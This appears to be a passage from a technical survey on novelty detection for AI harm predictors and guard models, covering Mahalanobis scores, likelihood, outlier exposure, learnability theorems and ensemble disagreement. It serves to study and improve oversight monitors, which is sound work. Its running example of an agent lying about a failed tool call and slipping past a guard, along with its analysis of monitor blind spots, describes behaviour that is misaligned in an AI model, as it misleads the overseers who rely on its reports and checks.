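### Irrelevant dimensions

Even when a network preserves the relevant distinction, the Mahalanobis distance can miss it, because the distance adds up deviations over all features, including those unrelated to the novelty.

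Suppose the features are independent and each has a variance of 1. Novel inputs differ from familiar ones in a single feature, which is shifted by 4 standard deviations. If the score uses only that feature, the squared distance averages 1 for familiar inputs and 17 for novel ones, and the AUROC is 0.995. With 1,000 features, the averages are 1,000 and 1,016. But the squared distance of a familiar input then has a standard deviation of about 45, nearly three times the difference of 16, so the AUROC drops to about 0.60.

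Li and colleagues measured this loss on the same four ImageNet classifiers. They ran principal component analysis on familiar and novel images together to find the directions along which the features vary most. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. Keeping only these directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

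A deployed system could not choose directions this way, because the choice requires the novel images in advance. Directions chosen for one kind of novelty also do not carry over to another. In one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures, plants and animals. Some methods try to find the irrelevant directions from familiar data alone. One of them, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. On the transformers, it brought little improvement or made the results worse. Adding the softmax confidence to the Mahalanobis score helped on textures for some networks but gave no consistent advantage elsewhere.

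For a harm predictor, the language of a message is probably an irrelevant dimension, which may explain why the distance-based score that Feng and colleagues tested gave false alarms on Swahili.

### Likelihood and perplexity

A generative model can score novelty without using features that a classifier learned for its own task. It learns the distribution of the training inputs without labels and assigns each input a likelihood $p(x)$, where a low value suggests that the input is novel.

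A language model calculates the likelihood of a text by multiplying the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Long texts therefore have tiny likelihoods, and perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the $T$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A high perplexity suggests that an input is novel. If three tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

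*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) tested the perplexity of the outputs of summarisation and translation models. The values for familiar and novel documents overlapped heavily. A model trained to summarise one collection of news articles even had lower perplexity on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which it had not trained on, than on articles from its own collection.

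### The ratio of two densities

A poorly trained model could explain such results, but even a perfect model of the familiar data can be a poor detector. Let $p(x)$ be the density of familiar inputs, $q(x)$ the density of novel inputs, and $\pi$ the share of inputs that are novel. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{novel}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,q(x)}{\pi\,q(x)+(1-\pi)\,p(x)}$$

This probability rises with the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$. Knowing $p(x)$ alone fixes only the denominator of the ratio.

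Li and colleagues illustrate the difference between density and density-ratio scores with familiar data from $N(0,1)$, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel data from $N(2,1)$. The familiar density is 0.054 at both $x=2$ and $x=-2$, so a score based on it alone rates the two points as equally novel. The ratio of novel to familiar density is $e^{2x-2}$, which is 7.4 at $x=2$ but only 0.0025 at $x=-2$. An input at $-2$ is therefore almost certainly from the familiar source, even though it is unusual.

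The cost of ignoring $q$ can be calculated exactly. Let $X$ be a random familiar input and $Y$ a random novel one. Scoring by the familiar density ranks inputs by their distance from 0, so the novel input scores higher when $|Y|>|X|$. This happens when $Y-X$ and $Y+X$ have the same sign. The two quantities are independent Gaussians with mean 2 and variance 2. The ratio ranks inputs by $x$ itself, so there the novel input scores higher when $Y>X$. With $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$, the two results are:

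$$\text{AUROC}_{p}=\Phi(\sqrt2)^2+\Phi(-\sqrt2)^2\approx0.855\qquad \text{AUROC}_{q/p}=\Phi(\sqrt2)\approx0.921$$

A wrong model can therefore outperform the true one. A Gaussian centred at −3 fits the familiar data poorly, but its density falls steadily across almost all the inputs that occur. It therefore ranks them in almost the same order as the ratio does, and also reaches 0.921.

The ratio works only if the developer knows where the novel inputs will come from. If they come from $N(-2,1)$ instead, the ratio calculated for $N(2,1)$ has an AUROC of 0.079, far worse than chance, while the familiar density $p(x)$ still achieves 0.855. A developer who doesn't know $q$ can use $p(x)$ as a safer score, or learn something about $q$ from examples of novel inputs.

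Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for essentially any score there is some distribution of novel inputs that the score detects no better than chance. For the score above, one such distribution is the positive half of $N(0,1)$, because distances from 0 have the same distribution for these novel inputs as for the familiar ones.

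Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real data. They modelled the features of an ImageNet classifier with the class Gaussians used in the Mahalanobis score, then worsened the fit by moving the covariance matrix step by step towards one with equal variances and no correlations. The likelihood of familiar images fell, but the AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD rose at every step. They also trained generative models of several sizes on pictures of faces. As the models assigned higher likelihoods to new faces, their detection of CIFAR-10 images first improved and then declined.

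Density also depends on the scale used to record the input, but the ratio does not. Suppose a model of payments has a density of 0.01 per dollar at \$10 and 0.001 per dollar at \$1,000, so the larger payment looks more novel. If the developer records the natural logarithm of the amount instead, each density is multiplied by the amount. The densities become 0.1 and 1, and the smaller payment looks more novel.

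### High likelihood for foreign images

The failure can be much worse than a lower AUROC. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that calculates exact likelihoods, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.39, where a lower value means a more likely image. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the total difference is about 3,300 bits, and the model gave a typical house-number photograph a density roughly $2^{3300}$ times higher. Glow trained on pictures of clothing also assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits, and two other families of generative models showed the same pattern. In such cases, a detector that flags low likelihoods would rank most images from outside the training distribution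 as more familiar than the training data.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, argue that models like Glow have this problem because they mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other. These relations are not specific to animals or vehicles, and they can make a smooth picture of a digit easy to predict. Li and colleagues tested a newer type of model, a diffusion model like those behind many current image generators, trained on ImageNet. It detected novel plants and animals fairly well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct from noisy versions without having trained on them.

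Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a fix based on the fact that the most likely outcome can be very unusual. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet that sequence occurs only about three times in 100,000. Nearly all sequences that occur contain around 90 heads, because there are far more sequences of that kind. Similarly, a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions has its highest density at the mean, but almost all samples lie about $\sqrt d$ standard deviations away. The outcomes whose likelihood is close to the average form the typical set.

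Their test therefore flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. For a batch of $M$ inputs, it calculates

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\ln p(x_m)-\hat H\right|$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\ln p(x)$ over the training data. To set the threshold, the developer draws many random batches of the same size from held-out familiar data and finds the value that nearly all of them stay below.

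With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged every batch of ten house-number images but only 42% of batches of two. It wrongly flagged 1% of familiar batches of ten. With the model trained on clothing, it flagged 100% of batches of ten handwritten digits and 14% of batches of two. The weak results on small batches are a serious limitation for a harm predictor, which usually has to judge one message or action at a time. The test is better suited to slower jobs, such as checking whether a day's traffic has changed. Even large batches do not help when familiar and novel inputs have similar likelihoods. Glow trained on faces assigned almost the same range of likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images as to new faces, and the test could not separate them.

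Researchers also disagree about the reasoning behind the repair. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) generalises the test and argues from its good results that high likelihoods for foreign images do not prove that a model is badly fitted. Zhang and colleagues reply that the typicality argument only works if the distribution behind CIFAR-10 can produce house numbers, even if very rarely. They find this implausible because even an endless supply of animal and vehicle pictures would contain no house numbers. If so, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, and their high likelihood must be an error of the trained model. The finding about neighbouring pixels fits this explanation well.

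Li and colleagues add that typicality depends on which property the developer measures. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the point whose coordinates are all 1 lies exactly at the typical distance from the mean. But the average of its coordinates is 1, which is very atypical, since the average for a random sample is almost always within 0.06 of zero.

Familiar and novel inputs to a harm predictor are far more likely to overlap than images of house numbers and animals are. An agent may issue the same delete command in a routine clean-up and in a kind of task absent from the training data. A detector that receives only the command must give both cases the same score. Zhang and colleagues prove that no detector can be free of errors when the distributions of familiar and novel inputs overlap, however well it models the familiar data.

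## Training a detector on examples of novelty

A developer who doesn't know where novel inputs will come from can guess, collect inputs from outside the training distribution, and train the predictor on them. Researchers call these inputs outliers. For a guard model, they might be web pages, or types of conversation missing from the labelled data.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to be as unsure as possible about outliers. Their method adds a second term to the usual training loss:

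$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\ln p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term rewards confidence in the correct label on familiar inputs. The second is smallest when all $K$ labels have the same probability, $1/K$, on an outlier. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. The lie about the failed tool call has label probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, so its second term is 1.97. That term would fall to 0.69 if both probabilities were 0.5. After training, the detector again uses low confidence as the sign of novelty.

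Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on novel data that did not overlap with the outliers. Training with Wikipedia sentences as outliers raised a film-review classifier's average AUROC from 0.616 to 0.893, and training with web images raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's from 0.893 to 0.978. The outliers did not have to resemble the novel inputs closely. For example, ordinary photographs helped a house-number classifier detect emojis. A variant of the method also partly corrected a generative model that, like Glow, assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. It raised the model's AUROC on house numbers from 0.158 to 0.758.

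The choice of outliers still mattered. Training on familiar images with added noise did not teach the classifier to detect other kinds of novelty, and using the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as outliers hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. Variety mattered more than quantity, and 50,000 varied images worked almost as well as a larger set. With text, networks could learn to recognize the outliers by superficial cues, and detection improved when preprocessing made the outliers more like the familiar text.

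Guards are particularly at risk of learning superficial cues. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that outliers representative of future inputs are hard to find, so developers use a large, varied collection such as the web text in C4 instead. A guard trained with web pages as its outliers could reduce its loss just by learning to tell web pages from conversations, and it would still not flag the lie about the tool call as novel.

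### An "anything else" class

The alternative is to give the classifier one more label, "anything else", and train it to assign that label to all outliers. The probability of the extra label is then the novelty score.

In the ideal case, both methods learn the same quantity. Let $p(x)$ be the density of familiar inputs, $\tilde q(x)$ the density of the training outliers, and $P(k\mid x)$ the true probability of label $k$ for a familiar input. If outliers have weight $\lambda$ in both losses, the classifiers that minimise them have these outputs:

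$$\underbrace{p_k=(1-w)\,P(k\mid x)+\frac wK}_{\text{outlier exposure}}\qquad \underbrace{p_{K+1}=w}_{\text{extra class}}\qquad w=\frac{\lambda\,\tilde q(x)}{p(x)+\lambda\,\tilde q(x)}$$

The quantity $w$ has the same form as $P(\text{novel}\mid x)$ in Bayes' rule, except that the training outliers replace the novel inputs the system will receive. Both methods therefore assume that future novel inputs will fall where training outliers are common relative to familiar inputs. Where neither kind of training data occurs, $w$ is undefined (0/0), and the output depends on how the network generalises.

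*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that many methods trained on outliers estimate combinations of the same core quantities. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure and the best score from a classifier with an extra class for outliers both had an average AUROC of 0.902.

Outlier exposure pushes the harm estimate for an outlier towards 0.5, which is also the correct estimate for the familiar server restart, so a guard cannot tell the two cases apart from the estimate alone. With an extra class, the guard can tell them apart because $w$ is near 1 for the outlier and near 0 for the restart. Outlier exposure has the advantage that an estimate of 0.5 already exceeds a cost-based threshold such as 0.2, so the system flags the outlier without a separate rule.

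### How well the guess carries over

Li and colleagues trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with an extra class for outliers whose only training examples were cups and skyscrapers. They then tested it on images from the other CIFAR-100 classes. It recognised bottles and cans as novel but not hamsters and mice, which are more like the familiar classes. They conclude that the method works only when the novel inputs closely resemble the training outliers.

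Two classes are a very small sample of everything else, however. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) used 1,600 varied images as outliers for an apple leaf disease classifier. An extra class separated the leaves from cars, textures and flowers, three test sets kept out of training, with an AUROC of at least 0.999. Outlier exposure achieved 0.826 to 0.933, and maximum softmax probability without outliers achieved 0.415 to 0.775. Hendrycks and colleagues had instead found an extra class less competitive than outlier exposure. Shah's two methods also differed in their starting models as well as their losses, since the extra-class network was trained from a general image model while outlier exposure adjusted a finished leaf classifier.

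Apple leaves are probably an easy case, because almost nothing else looks like one. A guard's familiar inputs are much more varied, and a new kind of harm may differ from them in a single detail. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that the method does not solve problems where normal data are highly diverse or anomalies are very subtle. For example, random natural images were not very informative as outliers for finding manufacturing defects. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as familiar data and 800 others as outliers. Standard outlier exposure had an average AUROC of 0.858 on separate novel sets, but its FPR@95 was 69%.

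### The cost on inputs that only changed form

Li and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 networks trained normally and with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most novel image sets, but not of handwritten digits, probably because digits look so unlike natural photographs. It also lowered accuracy by over 10% on images of familiar classes that differed in form from the training images, such as blurred images or pictures from other collections.

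The formula for $w$ suggests a reason. If the changed images look more like the outliers than like the training images, $w$ is near 1 and all labels have nearly the same probability, so a small error can determine which label is most probable. A guard exposed to outliers in many languages might similarly become worse at judging a message in Swahili.

Outlier exposure need not reduce accuracy on unchanged familiar data. Shah's classifier was 93.4% accurate before outlier exposure and 93.6% accurate after it, with a reduced learning rate. Shah did not measure accuracy on leaves photographed in a new way, so the result does not answer the objection. *AOE* (2026) argues that training towards equal probabilities suppresses differences between predictions too strongly. It replaces the equal probabilities with the network's own prediction at a raised temperature.

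### Why no detector works for every source of novelty

A better collection of outliers improves the guess about what novel inputs will look like, but developers still have to guess. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that in several settings no algorithm trained only on familiar data can succeed against every possible source of novel inputs.

For example, suppose 90% of an agent's familiar actions list files and 10% delete files in bulk. After deployment, half of all actions will come from a new source. In the "deletion world", this source produces only bulk deletions, and in the "payment world" it produces only payments. A detector can safely flag payments in both worlds, but whether it should flag deletions depends on which world it is in.

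| Rule for bulk deletions | Error rate in the deletion world | Error rate in the payment world |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Accept | 0.50 | 0 |

The best detector flags deletions in the deletion world and accepts them in the payment world. The familiar data are the same in both, so an algorithm that learns from them cannot tell which world it is in. Flagging all deletions gives an error rate 0.05 above the best possible in the payment world, and accepting them all gives one 0.45 above the best possible in the deletion world. The best compromise is to flag a random 90% of deletions, which leaves an excess of 0.045 in each world, however many familiar actions the developer collects. Outliers from a third source would not help, because they are equally compatible with both worlds.

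Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the theory and define success formally. A domain $D$ is a pair of distributions, one familiar and one novel. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is novel, a detector $h$ has the risk

$$r_\alpha(h,D)=\alpha\,m(h,D)+(1-\alpha)\,f(h,D)$$

where $m$ is the share of novel inputs it accepts and $f$ is its error rate on familiar inputs. Detection is learnable over a set of domains, for a class $\mathcal H$ of detectors, if there is an algorithm $A$ and a bound $\epsilon(n)$ that shrinks to zero, such that for every domain in the set and every $\alpha$

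$$\mathbb E_S\big[r_\alpha(A(S),D)\big]-\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}r_\alpha(h,D)\le\epsilon(n)$$

The $n$ training examples $S$ come only from the familiar distribution, and the same bound must hold for every domain. In the example, the left side must be at least 0.045 in at least one of the two worlds.

Detection is not learnable over the set of all domains for any class that contains at least two different ways of dividing inputs into familiar and novel. The proof relies on domains in which familiar and novel inputs overlap, as the deletions do. A second theorem covers domains without overlap, where detection is still not learnable if the class meets three conditions: for every input, it contains a detector that flags that input; there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept; and its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is, and a finite value is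 normally enough for supervised learning.

When familiar and novel inputs don't overlap, the difficulty is that the training data don't include every familiar input. Suppose there are a million equally common familiar commands, and the training data contain 1,000 of them. A detector that accepts every command outside the training data misses all the novel ones, while a detector that flags all those commands raises a false alarm on 99.9% of familiar commands. More data would eventually cover the million, but no fixed amount is enough when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

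### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Fang and colleagues also prove that if familiar and novel inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable for sufficiently large standard neural networks exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Messages of limited length meet this condition, but there are far too many of them for the result to be useful in practice.

If inputs are bounded and there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when the domains are compatible. Domains are compatible if, for each familiar distribution, a single detector can come arbitrarily close to the lowest error both on familiar inputs and on every novel source that might accompany them. The example fails this condition because one goal requires flagging deletions and the other requires accepting them.

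Detection is also learnable when a minimum distance separates familiar inputs from novel ones, again with some limits on the range of inputs. Given enough data, a detector can then identify novel inputs by their distance from the nearest familiar example.

Garov and Chaudhuri refined these results in 2025 by distinguishing two kinds of learnability. Under uniform learnability, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough for a given error, whichever domain turns out to be real. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm always gets there after finitely many examples, but the number depends on the domain. They assume throughout that familiar and novel inputs do not overlap, and ask what else is necessary:

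| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| A known minimum distance $\tau$ separates familiar from novel inputs | yes | yes, if the familiar inputs span less than a known distance |
| The density of familiar or of novel inputs changes smoothly, at a known maximum rate | yes | yes, if the familiar inputs span less than a known distance |
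| Familiar inputs occupy a convex region (in two or more dimensions) | no | no |
| Familiar inputs occupy a convex region and have a density | yes | no |

When a minimum distance $\tau$ exists, the algorithm accepts an input if it lies within $\tau$ of some training example and flags it otherwise. This is nearest-neighbour detection with $k=1$. It never accepts a novel input, because no novel input can be that close to a training example, and it raises fewer false alarms as the training data grow.

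Without further assumptions, no algorithm can keep its expected risk below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every domain, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of inputs that are novel. If 10% of inputs are novel, this bound is 0.09, just below the 0.10 risk of a system that accepts every input. The proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever the class contains a perfect detector.

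These are worst-case results. Garov and Chaudhuri think practical methods may succeed because real data and common benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and novel inputs. A developer can't assume that harm prediction data has these properties, because a dangerous action may differ only slightly from a routine one.

### Stating and testing the assumption

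The developer of a novelty detector for a harm predictor has to assume something about what novelty will look like, and can write that assumption down. For example, the developer might assume that every new kind of dangerous action lies at least $\tau$ from all training actions in a particular set of features, or that new kinds of deception differ from honest conversations in the same ways as the known kinds do. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that estimating a classifier's accuracy after a distribution shift also requires assumptions, because a method that is correct for one type of shift can be wrong for another.

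A developer can test the assumption by making the training outliers different from the test outliers. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) divides its outlier sets into a group close to the familiar data and a group far from it, then trains a detector on one group and tests it on the other. For the guard that Feng and colleagues built, a developer could train on outliers from six of the seven unfamiliar kinds of failure, test on the seventh, and repeat this for each kind. The test should also include harmless and harmful messages in new languages and formats, because outlier exposure can reduce accuracy on them. If the detector fails on a held-out kind, the assumption is false for that kind, but a success supports the assumption only for future cases that differ from the training outliers about as much as the held-out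 kind did.

Developers can also use unlabelled inputs from actual use, so that they rely less on guessing what novel inputs will look like. Shah tested one such method, WOODS, on an unlabelled mixture of roughly equal numbers of leaves and outliers. Its AUROC was 0.762 to 0.874, better than softmax probability but worse than outlier exposure with labelled outliers. Inputs collected from use can represent only the kinds of novelty that have already reached the system.

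## Disagreement within an ensemble

Training on outliers requires guessing what novel inputs will look like. Ensemble disagreement seems to avoid this, because the developer can train all the members only on familiar data.

### Building a deep ensemble

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the standard method, the deep ensemble. The developer trains several networks, typically five, with the same architecture and training data. Each starts from different random weights and receives the examples in a different random order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' probabilities. Older methods such as random forests also give each member its own random sample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Doing this made deep ensembles worse.

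Since many rules fit the training data equally well, a member's random initialization can influence which one it learns. Training pushes the members towards the same answer on familiar inputs, but nothing in the training loss makes them agree on other inputs.

Two rules fit the training conversations of the guard that had seen only successful tool calls: "tool calls are safe" and "truthful reports of tool calls are safe". Ensemble members that learned different rules would disagree about the lie. But this works only if the random start affects which rule a member learns. If training nearly always produces the simpler rule, all five members let the lie through.

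The early results were encouraging. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, and adding members increased the ensembles' uncertainty about the letters. But the members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

### Measuring disagreement with mutual information

Let $p_1,\dots,p_J$ be the harm estimates of $J$ members and $\bar p$ their average. For an ensemble, the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, here in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), becomes

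$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}H(p_j)}_{\text{average member entropy}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The mutual information $I$ is zero when all members give the same estimate and positive otherwise. Here are three inputs scored by five members:

| Input | Harm estimates | Average | Total (nats) | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
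|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command from an unfamiliar tool | 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.90, 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Restart of a shared server | 0.5 from all five | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Lie about a failed tool call | 0.02 from all five | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

For the command, the total is $-0.2\ln0.2-0.8\ln0.8=0.50$. The members' entropies are 0.098, 0.135, 0.098, 0.325 and 0.135, which average 0.16, so the mutual information is 0.34. The average estimate of 0.20 is below a threshold of 0.5, so the command would pass, but the mutual information is high because one member strongly disagrees with the others. Mutual information doesn't indicate which side is right, since replacing every estimate $p$ with $1-p$ leaves it unchanged. A high value is therefore a reason to abstain but isn't evidence of harm.

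The lie is harmful and all five members misjudge it, yet its mutual information is zero, the same as for the restart, which they judge correctly. Real guards can fail this way too. An ensemble of five guards caught 29.5% of the unfamiliar failures, compared with 31.3% for a single guard, because the members' outputs were highly correlated, as Feng and colleagues found.

### How many members an ensemble is worth

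Most ensembles fall somewhere between independent members and identical ones. Let $e_j$ be the error of member $j$, its estimate minus the true harm probability. Suppose that across inputs each error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and that the average correlation between the errors of two members is $\rho$. The average error $\bar e$ has the variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{1}{J^2}\Big[\underbrace{J\sigma^2}_{\text{variances}}+\underbrace{J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}_{\text{covariances}}\Big]=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}=\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}},\qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

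The effective ensemble size $J_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent members whose average would be equally accurate:

| Members | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.4$ | $\rho=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 2.5 | 1.25 |

For any positive correlation, the effective size can never exceed $1/\rho$, however many members the developer adds.

Correlation between the members' errors also makes their disagreement misleading. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that the average squared distance of the members' estimates from their mean has an expected value of $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(J-1)/J$. With five members and $\rho=0.8$, this is $0.16\sigma^2$, while the variance of the average error is $0.84\sigma^2$. An engineer who assumed that the members were independent would infer from this disagreement that the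 average error has a variance of only $0.04\sigma^2$, which is 1/21 of the true value.

Using models from different developers reduces the correlation but does not remove it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority vote of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. Independent votes with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy.

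All nine models agreed on the label for 319 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. A system that abstained whenever the models disagreed would have accepted all 29. Some of them may reflect ambiguous sentences rather than clear mistakes, since Kohli deliberately included items that people disagree about. But differences in difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall, depending on how finely Kohli graded difficulty.

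### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

A better formula for disagreement would not solve this problem. Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores, by themselves, cannot identify the error that all members share. They write member $j$'s score for an input $x$ as

$$r_j(x)=q(x)+b_j+e_j(x)$$

where $q(x)$ is the true value, $b_j$ is a constant offset, and the error $e_j(x)$ averages zero over the inputs under comparison, such as the actions an agent might take in one situation. Now choose any function $h(x)$ that also averages zero over these inputs. Add it to the true value and subtract it from every member's error:

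$$q'(x)=q(x)+h(x)\qquad e'_j(x)=e_j(x)-h(x)$$

The two changes cancel, so every score $r_j(x)$ stays the same, but the average error changes by $-h(x)$. The same scores can therefore occur with very different shared errors.

For example, suppose two actions are equally common and three members give each of them the estimates 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Two possible worlds fit these estimates:

| | Action A | Action B |
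|---|---|---|
| True harm probability in world 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average error in world 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True harm probability in world 2 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Average error in world 2 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The ensemble gives the same scores in both worlds, although in world 1 it is right on average and in world 2 it rates a dangerous action and a safe one the same. Mutual information, like anything else computed from the scores, therefore cannot distinguish the two worlds. To do that, a developer needs either outside information or an assumption about how the errors arise. Afrin and Shihab mention CARE, a method that assumes a particular structure of hidden causes behind the shared errors and can recover those causes if that structure is correct.

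The outside information can be a reference value for each input, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. For an action predictor, the developer could run actions in an isolated copy of the system and record the damage. Subtracting the anchor from each member's score reveals the error that the members share. The anchor's error $\eta$ also enters every difference equally, so it looks like part of that shared error. If $\eta$ is independent of the members' errors and has variance $\tau^2$, the measured variance of the average error is too large by $\tau^2$, while the disagreement stays the same. In the earlier example with $\sigma^2=1$, an anchor with $\tau^2=0.5$ would raise the measured variance from 0.84 to 1.34.

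A second anchor solves this if its error is independent of the first anchor's error and of the members' errors. The covariance of the two measured errors is then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\bar e-\eta_1,\ \bar e-\eta_2)=\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)$$

because all the terms that contain an anchor's error are zero. In simulations, this came within 0.002 of the true variance. Good pairs of anchors are hard to find in practice. Two learned anchors from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so on the latter they tended to rank responses in opposite orders. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an exact check and a model's judgement.

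They also derived a guaranteed upper limit on the error variance from two anchors. With 80 mathematics problems, the limit was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs of responses. Even a precise measurement applies only to inputs like those with anchors. A developer who checks a thousand familiar commands in isolation still doesn't know what error the members share on a new tool.

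### Disagreement as a novelty score for images

An ensemble whose members share errors might still be useful if they disagreed more on novel inputs than on familiar ones. Two 2022 studies of image classifiers found this extra disagreement less useful than researchers had expected.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine sets of novel images. These are the average FPR@95 values, where lower is better:

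| Score | FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 62.1% |
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 78.8% |
| Average member entropy | 57.5% |
| Total entropy of the ensemble | 58.0% |
| Energy of a single network | 47.7% |
| Energy averaged over the members | 43.4% |

The ensemble improved novelty detection, but not because its members disagreed on novel inputs. Mutual information, which measures that disagreement, performed worse than the entropy of a single network. Adding it to the members' average entropy, which gives the total entropy, did not improve on the average alone. Xia and Bouganis conclude that an ensemble detects novelty better because each member is a separate detector that makes its own mistakes, and averaging reduces them. On this account, a developer should average the best available novelty score over the members rather than measure how much their predictions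 differ.

Mutual information did poorly because the members were already unsure about many novel images, and two members can disagree strongly only if both are fairly confident. Harm estimates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, for instance, have a mutual information of just 0.013 nats. The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information did best. Its novel images were selected because a trained network classified them confidently, so it is more relevant to a harm predictor that is both confident and wrong. This result is the study's best evidence for measuring disagreement. But the selection targeted the confident mistakes of one network, and the five members often made different mistakes on those images, which the members of the guard ensemble evidently did not do.

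Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, studied images that came from new sources but belonged to familiar classes. The ensemble members disagreed more on these images than on familiar ones. However, when individual members were equally uncertain about familiar images and images from new sources, disagreement was almost the same on both, so it added almost nothing to the members' own uncertainty.

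Abe and colleagues then compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network of equal overall performance. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single small network. The two improvements correlated at 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. The ensemble and the larger network mostly helped on the same images, so a better single model would provide much of the ensemble's benefit. The researchers still recommend ensembles as a convenient way to improve predictions, but warn against relying on disagreement to measure uncertainty when the correct answers are unknown.

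Later theory partly explains these results. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) analyses models large enough to memorise their training data and finds that the variance among them differs from established measures of uncertainty. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that if each member is an average of many models, disagreement between members shrinks to zero as more models are averaged, and links this effect to large models in general. Averaging removes the random differences between members but not the error they share.

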